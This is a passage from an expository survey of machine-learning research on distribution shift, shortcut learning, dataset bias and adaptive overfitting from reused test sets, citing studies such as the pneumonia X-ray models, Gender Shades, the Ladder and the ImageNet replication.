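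Nobody can estimate λ without target labels. Suppose that hill papayas look exactly like harbour papayas, but the ones that look tasty are bitter and the others are delicious. Δ is then zero, but the model gets 92% of the hill papayas wrong, compared with 8% at the harbour, and its island-wide error is 29%. In ordinary learning, researchers can tell from a high training error that no model in the class suits the task. Ben-David and colleagues pointed out that researchers cannot use source data to tell this about the target. They assumed that λ is small in realistic problems, because a rule that is simple in one setting is usually about as simple in the other.

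They illustrated the other two terms with a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. They trained it on 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on biomedical abstracts. With three million yes-or-no features, the program fitted the newspaper text almost perfectly, but a classifier could easily tell the two kinds of text apart, and 25.3% of the biomedical labels were wrong. Randomly compressing the features made the two kinds of text hard to distinguish but lost so much information that the error rose to 56.1%. A method that described words using features common to both kept both terms low and had an error of 21.6%.

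Researchers later trained networks to remove information about which distribution an input came from, which lowers Δ but can backfire. At the clinic described earlier, 30% of patients have flu in winter and 3% in summer. If the network's internal description of patients has the same distribution in both seasons, any model that uses only this description must diagnose flu equally often in both. Its winter and summer error rates then add up to at least 27%.

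A few labelled target examples can help more. Ben-David and colleagues worked out how much weight to give them relative to plentiful source examples. In their sentiment classification experiments, an intermediate weight worked better than using either set alone or weighting every example equally.

### Telling datasets apart

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested whether image collections represented the visual world as their makers intended. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known datasets and trained a simple classifier to name the dataset each image came from, which is essentially the same task as estimating Δ. The classifier was right 39% of the time on new images, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added data.

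Part of this was to be expected, because the datasets had different purposes, and some contained mostly landscapes and others single objects. But when Torralba and Efros cropped images from five datasets to show only the cars, a classifier still identified the right dataset 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, while ImageNet had many racing cars.

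They then trained a car classifier on each of six datasets and tested each classifier on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images containing a car above the others. The mean score was 53.4% on the classifier's own dataset and 27.5% on the other five. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 had the largest fall, from 96.9% to 26.7%, while the one trained on PASCAL fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%. But a classifier trained to find people in ImageNet did better elsewhere, averaging 33.9% compared with 20.7% on ImageNet, because two of the other datasets were much easier.

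Some of the bias lay in the images without cars. A dataset can include only a tiny sample of everything that is not a car, and a classifier may do well by learning what is peculiar to that sample. When Torralba and Efros kept the same test cars but drew the car-free test images from all six datasets, detection performance fell by about 20% on three popular datasets.

Over the next decade researchers built far larger collections from the web. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming game with three of them, YFCC, CC and DataComp, using a million training images from each. A neural network identified the right dataset for 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% for guessing. Across all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from a group of six, accuracy was always above 62%, and it was above 80% in 16 cases. They also split one dataset at random into several "datasets".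 The network could tell these apart only by memorising individual images, and what it learned did not carry over to new ones.

It is less clear what the network had recognised. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%, while 20 human experts averaged 45.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of the signal comes from the images' original resolution, which leaves traces after resizing. They gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100×100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and one network assigned 808 of them to DataComp. When they grouped real images by content, without using the dataset names, the groups matched the datasets for only 46.95% of images.

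This probably understates the differences in content, because the grouping method did not look for differences between datasets. A simple classifier that Saleknia and Sabokrou trained on the same descriptions of the images reached 66.9%, though some traces of resolution may remain in those too. Still, given their experiments, high accuracy in the naming game is weak evidence that models will fail. Two collections can be easy to tell apart because of a detail irrelevant to recognising cars, and that detail does harm when it also predicts the label.

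### Hospitals and faces

In medicine such details often do predict the label. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. It measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

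| Training data | AUC on new X-rays from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The model trained on data from both hospitals looked much better than the others when tested on combined data, with an AUC of 0.931, but its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The combined AUC was higher mostly because of comparisons between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. In about three quarters of the pairs used to calculate the combined AUC, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it came from the NIH. A rule that ignored the X-ray and used only the hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

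The network could easily learn such a rule. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

To test whether this caused the drop, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate in training, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia,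 but the gap between the hospitals and Indiana is negligible in the first case and far too large to be chance in the second. Overfitting does not explain the second gap, because all these results come from held-out patients.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often took X-rays of infected patients from one database and normal X-rays from another. In one experiment in *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis*, the normal X-rays for testing came from a different database than those for training. The network recognised 96% of the COVID-19 cases but almost none of the normal X-rays. It had probably learned to recognise the database that supplied the normal training X-rays instead of healthy lungs.

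Simpler models also fail in new hospitals. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, sold a model that warned staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was a logistic regression that Epic developed on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test on over 38,000 hospital stays. They found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*).

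The model detected 33% of sepsis cases and correctly gave no alert for 83% of stays without sepsis, according to Patient Safety Solutions. Sepsis occurred in 7% of stays. In 1,000 stays, the model would therefore raise about 181 alerts, 23 of them for sepsis cases, and miss 47 other cases.

Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how sepsis was defined, not from differences between patients. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. The team also excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. A hospital that wants early warnings needs the stricter test, but the gap between the AUCs does not measure how far performance would fall if only the hospital changed.

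A model can also do well on average while failing on a group that the test set barely includes. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that 79.6% of the people in one standard set of face images and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. They assembled a more balanced set of faces, from 1,270 members of parliament in African and European countries, and used it to test three companies' programs for classifying faces as male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

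If darker-skinned women make up 5% of a test set, an error rate of 34.7% on them adds only 1.7 percentage points to the overall error rate. A product could therefore score well on the usual tests and still fail this often for one group. Buolamwini and Gebru could not establish that a shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data caused the errors, because the companies had not published that data.

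### How a model learns a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not in the target distribution. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a dataset with an easily seen shortcut. The task is to distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. They switched 25% of the labels at random, so even a model that identifies every digit correctly agrees with the label only 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matches the label in 85% of the training images on average, but in only 10% of the target images.

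The table gives the expected numbers for 2,000 images of each kind.

| Features that match the label | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 1,275 | 150 |
| Shape only | 225 | 1,350 |
| Colour only | 425 | 50 |
| Neither | 75 | 450 |

Following the shape gives 75% accuracy on both the source and the target data, while following the colour gives 85% on the source and 10% on the target. When shape and colour conflict in the source data, colour is right in 425 of 650 images, so a model that minimises source error should always follow the colour. A larger source sample or a random test set drawn from the source would only confirm this.

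The bound of Ben-David and colleagues does not rule out this failure. The colour rule has a source error of 15%. If the class contains every rule based on shape and colour, Δ is 37.5 points and λ is 50 points. The three terms add up to 102.5%, so the bound allows any target error.

Networks also learn accidental features because they are easier to learn, even when those features are not more predictive. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes how this happens. Suppose most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background. A network soon uses the water to classify these photographs confidently, which brings their loss close to zero. They then contribute very little to further changes in the weights, so they do little to teach the network the shape of the bird. A large network can memorise the few remaining waterbirds, photographed on land,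 one by one. Overfitting to these exceptions thus helps the network keep a shortcut that came from sampling bias.

### Equal test scores and different behaviour

If colour had matched the label in 75% of the source images, the shape rule and the colour rule would have had the same test score. There would then be no basis in the source data for choosing between them, although the shape rule would score 75% on the target and the colour rule 10%. D'Amour and colleagues argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that this situation is common in practice.

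D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. The resulting models had almost identical accuracy on the ordinary test set, but their accuracies differed much more on pixelated or otherwise degraded photographs. The same happened with networks that looked for eye disease in photographs of the retina, when the researchers tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

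This differs from the pneumonia case, where a model that ignored the hospital would have scored lower on the joint test set. When several models have equal scores, a developer can choose the one that does best in the new setting without losing accuracy on the source. But this requires a further test, such as images from another camera, and the developer has to guess which differences will matter.

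### Training methods meant to resist shift

Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimisation on the coloured digits. The method uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and looks for a description of the inputs for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. In the training data, colour matched the label in 90% of images in one environment and 80% in the other, so the best use of colour differed between them. Shape was equally reliable in both. An ordinary network was 17% accurate on the target data, while one trained with invariant risk minimisation was about 67% accurate, close to the 75% achievable from shape alone. If colour had been equally reliable in both environments, the method would have had no basis for dropping it.

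Worst-group training minimises the average loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss, so it needs group labels. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied it to celebrity photographs in which few men are blond. At first it did no better than ordinary training, because the network fitted every training example, as in Byrd and Lipton's experiments with importance weights. Both methods classified about 41% of blond men correctly. With a strong penalty on large network weights, worst-group training raised the figure to about 87%.

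Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared fourteen methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, using a common test system called DomainBed. Each of its seven datasets contains several kinds of data, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Each model is trained on all but one kind and tested on the remaining one. With careful tuning, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also criticised earlier studies for being vague about how they had chosen settings, which can hide leakage such as tuning a method on the target data.

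Some of DomainBed's shifts, such as training on photographs and testing on cartoons, rarely arise in practice. In 2021 Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published WILDS, ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use, such as new hospitals, new wildlife cameras and satellite pictures from later years. Models did substantially worse after the shift, and in most cases neither invariant risk minimisation nor worst-group training closed the gap. Worst-group training did help models detect toxic online comments, where people had labelled the relevant groups.

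Training on more varied data has worked better. In the X-ray study, the model trained on two hospitals had the highest AUC in Indiana, even though it had learned to exploit the difference between them. Indiana had so few pneumonia cases that this is only weak evidence. Li and colleagues write that only making the training data more diverse had led to much progress, and that it works by bringing the new cases into the training distribution.

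They propose using a generative classifier instead. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns what inputs with each label look like, then picks the label under which the new input is most probable, taking into account how common each label is. Because it has to model the whole image, it cannot learn only the background. The table gives accuracy in percent, either on the group where the model does worst or in the new setting.

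| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best of three other remedies | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on unusual backgrounds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite pictures, later years | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| Toxic comments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

This is stronger evidence than most methods have, because Li and colleagues chose all settings without seeing the shifted data. But they trained every model from scratch, whereas most developers start from a network already trained on a large dataset, so the ordinary scores are lower than they would often be in practice. The generative classifier was also less accurate than ordinarily trained models on two of the unshifted test sets, scoring 79.8% against 90.6% on toxic comments.

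Other recent proposals need neither group labels nor separate environments. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses only the order in which the data was collected. Training penalises any internal representation from which a detector could identify a change in conditions during collection, such as a change in the colour of a robot's table. The method can only remove sensitivity to conditions that varied during collection. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that changing the weights in larger steps during training made networks rely less on shortcuts.

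Training on a large part of the web does not remove shortcuts either. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures. They began with 11,225 questions that the model GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and kept 124 for which people and further tests traced the error to a misleading feature. In one, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that it is raining. None of the 15 models got more than 37.9% of the 124 questions right, which is below the 40.7% expected from guessing, although they scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions.

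The scores are low partly because of how Yang and colleagues chose the questions, most obviously for GPT-4o itself, which scored 15.3%. Newer models have since replaced those they tested. Their training experiment is more informative. After they trained one model further on artificial pictures with misleading features, its accuracy on kinds of misleading feature it had not seen rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 percentage points, perhaps because the features that mislead in these pictures are usually helpful.

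### Predicting accuracy in a new setting

Despite these failures, models that score better on the source often score better on the target too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on pairs of datasets, including photographs, satellite pictures and images from wildlife cameras. On many pairs, accuracy on one dataset predicted accuracy on the other almost perfectly, once they stretched the scales near 0% and 100%. Nearly all the models did worse on the new data, but their ranking stayed roughly the same. In such cases, a developer could choose the best model using source data alone.

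The pattern was much weaker for tissue slides from a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Lin and colleagues trained models to rely on different features and found cases in which higher accuracy on the source went with lower accuracy on the target. They argued that earlier surveys had missed such cases because those surveys compared models trained in similar ways.

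The coloured digits can produce either pattern. If a model predicts from colour in a random fraction q of images and from shape in the rest, its accuracy is 75 + 10q percent on the source and 75 − 65q percent on the target, so each point gained on the source comes with a loss of 6.5 points on the target. If models instead rely on colour equally and differ in how well they recognise shapes, those that recognise shapes better are more accurate on both. The relation between source and target accuracy therefore depends on why the models differ, which can't be inferred from their source scores.

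Testing a model on a second dataset may not reveal its reliance on shortcuts, because the same shortcuts may work there too. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) examined models trained on one dataset, SQuAD, to answer questions by picking out a phrase from a text. A typical shortcut is to pick a phrase close to words that also appear in the question. They measured how much a model relied on a shortcut by comparing its accuracy on questions where the shortcut works with its accuracy on questions where it does not.

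Štefánik and colleagues then ranked the models by this measure of shortcut reliance and by their scores on several datasets. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation with the shortcut ranking was 0.70 for the ordinary SQuAD test, 0.75 for a dataset of news articles, 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. For finding the models that rely least on shortcuts, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions were much worse than a test on data like the training set. The researchers also trained a model on each dataset and found the same types of shortcut in all of them.

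Other researchers have tried to predict accuracy on the target from unlabelled inputs. Most classifiers give a confidence with each answer. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) choose a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out source examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. They then use the share of target inputs above the same threshold as the predicted accuracy on the target. On many image and text datasets, these predictions were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

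Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimate accuracy on a new dataset from how often pairs of networks agree, instead of from confidence. When networks' accuracies on two datasets lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of them agree tend to lie on the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so researchers can find the line from unlabelled inputs and use it to make the estimate.

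Both methods depend on how labels relate to inputs in the target, which cannot be determined from unlabelled inputs. For the coloured digits, the best possible model using shape and colour on the source data is right 94% of the time when the two agree and 65% when they conflict, and its confidence matches these figures. Conflicts are more common in the target, so its average confidence falls from 85% to 74%, but its accuracy falls to 10%. Garg and colleagues proved that no method can predict target accuracy from unlabelled inputs without some assumption about the shift.

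## Repeated use of the same test set (2015–2026)

Estimating a model's error on new cases takes labelled examples, which are expensive, so researchers share a few test sets and use them for years. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems writes in the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that more than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10. Its test images have stayed the same throughout.

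The Hoeffding bound in the first section assumes that nobody used the test examples to choose the model. If a researcher keeps only the changes that raise the test score, each later model depends on the test examples, and part of its score may come from chance features of those examples. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting.

Testing many models on the same test set does little harm if researchers choose them all in advance, because the union bound then requires only a slightly wider margin of error. The bound no longer holds when earlier scores influence which model they test next.

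### A score that rises with no learning

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how quickly reusing a test set can make scores misleading. They studied contests like those on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit predictions for hidden labels and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Suppose the n = 4,000 hidden labels are coin tosses, so that every method has a true accuracy of 50%. A contestant can still climb the leaderboard as follows.

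1. Submit k random labellings.
2. Keep those that score at least 50%.
3. For each case, submit the label that most of the kept labellings give it.

The score of a random labelling has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 0.79 percentage points. The kept labellings average about 0.4/√n above one half, so each is right on a given case with probability 50.63%. One such vote is nearly worthless, but there are about k/2 of them, and their errors are independent. The majority is right with probability of about

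Φ(0.56 × √(k/n)),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. When k is much smaller than n, this is roughly 1/2 + 0.23√(k/n).

With 400 submissions the vote scores about 57%, and with 1,600 about 64%. Picking the best single labelling would give only 52.3% and 52.7%, because its margin over 50% grows with √(log k) for k independent submissions, while the vote's margin grows with √k. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels counted towards the public score. The vote's public score rose quickly, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. Reporting coarser scores would not prevent this, since Blum and Hardt's proof holds even if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points here.

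Honest researchers follow a milder version of the random-label procedure when they try many small changes, keep those that raise the test score and combine them.

### Limiting what each score reveals

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) measured the risk of overfitting to a reused test set by how much information the feedback reveals. If all the feedback so far fits into b bits, it can lead a contestant to at most 2^b different next models, and the union bound covers all of them. With 10,000 test labels, an exact score has 10,001 possible values, or 13.3 bits. A thousand scores could carry 13,300 bits, more than the 10,000 bits that the labels can contain if there are two classes, and the bound becomes vacuous.

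Thresholdout is an algorithm that evaluates models on the test set without giving the analyst direct access to it. When a model's training and test scores are close, the analyst learns only that they are close, which is one bit of information. When the scores are far apart, the analyst gets the test score with random noise added. This use of noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics so that no single record has much effect on what is published. The analyst learns little about any one test example and so cannot fit it.

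With n i.i.d. test examples, Thresholdout can validly answer a number of questions exponential in n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits is at most quadratic in n. An earlier paper by the same group, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), had shown that differential privacy allows accurate answers to nearly exponentially many adaptive questions, but that method is too slow to use. Other researchers proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient algorithm can answer more than about n² questions from an adversary who knows the true distribution. Thresholdout can exceed this limit because most of its answers only confirm that the analyst has not overfit.

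Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm is for leaderboards, where contestants submit only predicted labels. It stores each contestant's lowest error so far. If a new submission beats that error by more than a fixed step η, the contestant sees the new error, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the contestant sees the previous error again.

An error rate can fall by a step of η only about 1/η times, so a record of when each improvement came and what error rate the contestant saw is enough to describe the whole history. For 1,000 submissions and a step of 5 percentage points, this record takes at most about 360 bits. With 10,000 labels and 95% confidence, the union bound then gives a margin of 11 points, plus 5 for the step. In general, for k submissions and n labels, the best step size gives a margin proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

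The Ladder guarantees that the leaderboard figure is within this margin of the lowest true error among all submissions so far, whatever the contestant's strategy. Contestants get no estimate for submissions that brought no clear improvement. A margin of 16 points is too wide to be useful, but the Ladder did much better in simulation. Blum and Hardt attacked a version that sets its own step size, and its bias was no larger than expected by chance from the best of k random labellings.

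In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added randomness to the algorithm and improved the rate from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4. Contestants can weaken the guarantee by opening several accounts. For a fixed margin, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a sample size that grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, because the contestants had barely overfitted. Blum and Hardt suggested that people who use a test set only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are following the Ladder without knowing it.

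### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) investigated whether years of reuse had made the best-known image benchmarks unreliable. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built new test sets for two of these benchmarks by repeating the steps used to create the originals as closely as they could.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew new images from the same larger collection as the original dataset and matched its mix of search keywords within each class. Two of them labelled the images in place of the student labellers, following the original instructions. The new test set has 2,000 images.

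ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photographs, which its makers found by searching sites such as Flickr. Recht and colleagues searched Flickr again for photographs uploaded in a similar period. They showed the candidates in grids of 48 to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who selected the images that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers saw each image, and its selection frequency is the share of them who selected it. The workers also judged some of the original images, so the researchers could pick ten new images per class, 10,000 in total, with about the same spread of selection frequencies as the originals.

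Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The top ImageNet model of 2018 fell to a level between the winners of 2013 and 2014, when a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the model's five best guesses.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
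| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

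The ranking of the models hardly changed, and straight lines fit the accuracies well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

### What the slopes imply

Let T be the original test set and T′ the new one, with D and D′ the distributions behind them. Recht and colleagues split the increase in error into three parts:

L_T′ − L_T = (L_D − L_T) + (L_D′ − L_D) + (L_T′ − L_D′)

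The adaptivity gap, L_D − L_T, is the amount by which the loss on the original test set is too low because people tuned the model on that set. The distribution gap, L_D′ − L_D, arises if the new images are harder. Recht and colleagues call L_T′ − L_D′ the generalisation gap, but here it is only the sampling error of the new test set, since nobody had fitted or chosen a model on those images. With 10,000 images, it is at most about 1 point either way at 95% confidence, far too small to explain an 11-point drop.

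The adaptivity gap cannot be separated from the distribution gap for a single model. But the models came from a decade of research in which each group built on earlier results on the same test set. If this reuse had caused overfitting, the later, more accurate models should have the largest adaptivity gaps. Part of each gain on the original test set would not carry over to the new one, so a fitted line should have a slope below 1. Both slopes were above 1. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 percentage points on the original ImageNet images and by 28.2 on the new ones.

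Harder images can produce a slope above 1. Recht and colleagues describe a model in which each classifier has a skill s and the difficulty of the images is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier's accuracy is Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the new images are harder by the same amount for every classifier, the number inside Φ falls equally for all of them. This lowers accuracy by fewer points for a classifier near 100% than for one near 75%, which makes the slope greater than 1.

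The CIFAR-10 results fit this closely. The number inside Φ falls by 0.45 for both the best network (from 2.14 to 1.70) and random features (from 1.06 to 0.62). A uniform increase in difficulty can therefore explain the pattern without an adaptivity gap that grows over time. On ImageNet, the number falls slightly more for PNASNet (0.36) than for AlexNet (0.31), a difference of about 1.5 points of accuracy. That could be mild adaptive overfitting, or the new images could vary more in difficulty.

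More direct evidence came from choosing the ImageNet images in other ways. When Recht and colleagues used the ten candidates per class that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original images. It was 3.2 points lower with candidates chosen at random from those selected by at least 70% of workers, and 11.8 points lower with the matched set. All three sets had correct labels and came from the same pool of photographs, but average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the first set and the matched set.

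The experiment cannot detect adaptive overfitting that inflates every model's test score by about the same number of points, however long the model was tuned on the test set, because this would not change the slope. Recht and colleagues say that ruling it out would probably require a test set drawn at random from the original distribution, and they knew of none for either benchmark.

### A bias in how the new images were matched

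Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the ImageNet drop to how selection frequencies were matched. Judgements from ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how recognisable an image is. Suppose an original image and a Flickr candidate both score 8 out of 10. The original comes from a set that ImageNet's makers had already filtered for clear images, so its true frequency is probably high. The candidate comes from an unfiltered pool with many unclear images, so its score is more likely to be too high by chance.

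Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. These coins match the rigged ones in the recorded flips, but they are still fair. Engstrom and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model. With their example settings, matching on ten workers' votes would leave 29% of the new set distributed like the unfiltered pool, and using 40 workers would reduce this to 9%.

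Recht and colleagues had checked how well the new images matched the originals and found average frequencies of 73% for the new images and 71% for the originals, but they used the same votes for this check as for choosing the new images. Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 fresh votes per image and found 80.7% for the new images and 85.2% for the originals. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

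This supports Recht and colleagues' view that the new images were harder. But it weakens their conclusion that classifiers fail even on a faithful copy of the test set, since the copy was less faithful than they thought. Adaptive overfitting could account for some of the remaining 3.6 points. The correction does not apply to CIFAR-10, because the researchers had not matched those images by workers' votes.

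### Thousands of submissions to one leaderboard

Kaggle contests avoid the problem of imitating a distribution because Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into two parts. The public part determines scores during the contest, and the private part determines the winner afterwards. A gap between the two scores is therefore evidence of adaptive overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

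They found very little overfitting. The largest contest scored by accuracy had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. By the formula above, that many random submissions would be enough to reach 58% accuracy on coin-toss labels. A speech-recognition contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples, enough to reach 94% if there were two classes. Yet in both contests public and private scores stayed close. Among the top tenth of submissions to the speech contest, private accuracy was about a point higher than public accuracy, whereas overfitting would have made it lower.

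In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference was within 2 points in either direction. The five with larger gaps each had an obvious defect. One had a non-random split, three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples, and one had about 4,000 examples from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

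Finer tests did find small effects, typically under 1 percentage point. In most of the largest contests, gaps between public and private accuracy were statistically significant more often than chance would predict. Significant gaps were most common among the top submissions and least common among teams' first attempts. Adaptive overfitting would produce this order, but many submissions are near copies of one another, which also distorts the test.

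Several explanations are plausible. Researchers may behave like the Ladder, as Blum and Hardt suggested. They may also submit a much narrower range of models than the theory allows for, since they don't usually test networks that fit their training data badly. Recht and colleagues had little evidence for choosing between these two explanations. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) adds that image classifiers make very similar predictions. The difference between two models' scores depends only on the examples where one is right and the other wrong, so when there are few of these, luck has less effect on which model looks better.

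### Benchmarks as a way of ranking models

Hardt, who co-wrote the papers on Thresholdout and the Ladder, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have restricted access to test sets, but they published them online. Hardt argues that this worked because benchmarks rank models well, even though the accuracies measured on them do not carry over to other datasets. Researchers need only the ranking to decide which design to build on.

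The best evidence for this is ImageNot, a dataset that Hardt's group made as unlike ImageNet as possible while keeping its size and number of classes. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the group chose images from a noisy web crawl using only the text of nearby captions. Well-known network designs trained from scratch on ImageNot ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same relative amount.

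Wrong labels distort measured accuracy more than they distort the ranking of models. Suppose there are two classes and 10% of test labels are flipped at random. A model with 90% accuracy then scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%, and one with 80% accuracy scores 74%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks first. Hardt's group proved that when annotators are unreliable, the best way to rank models is to label more examples once each rather than collect several labels per example.

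Hardt's account explains progress in image classification well, but it does not cover how well a model will work in use. A hospital needs to know how many cases a model will miss, which it cannot learn from a correct ranking. Rankings can also reverse. With the coloured digits, the models that relied most on colour had the best source accuracy and the worst target accuracy. ImageNot also tests designs retrained on new data, whereas a hospital usually buys a trained model.

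Hardt doubts that even the rankings of language models are reliable. Developers train these models on much of the web, so one model's training data may include more material resembling the test than another's. Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

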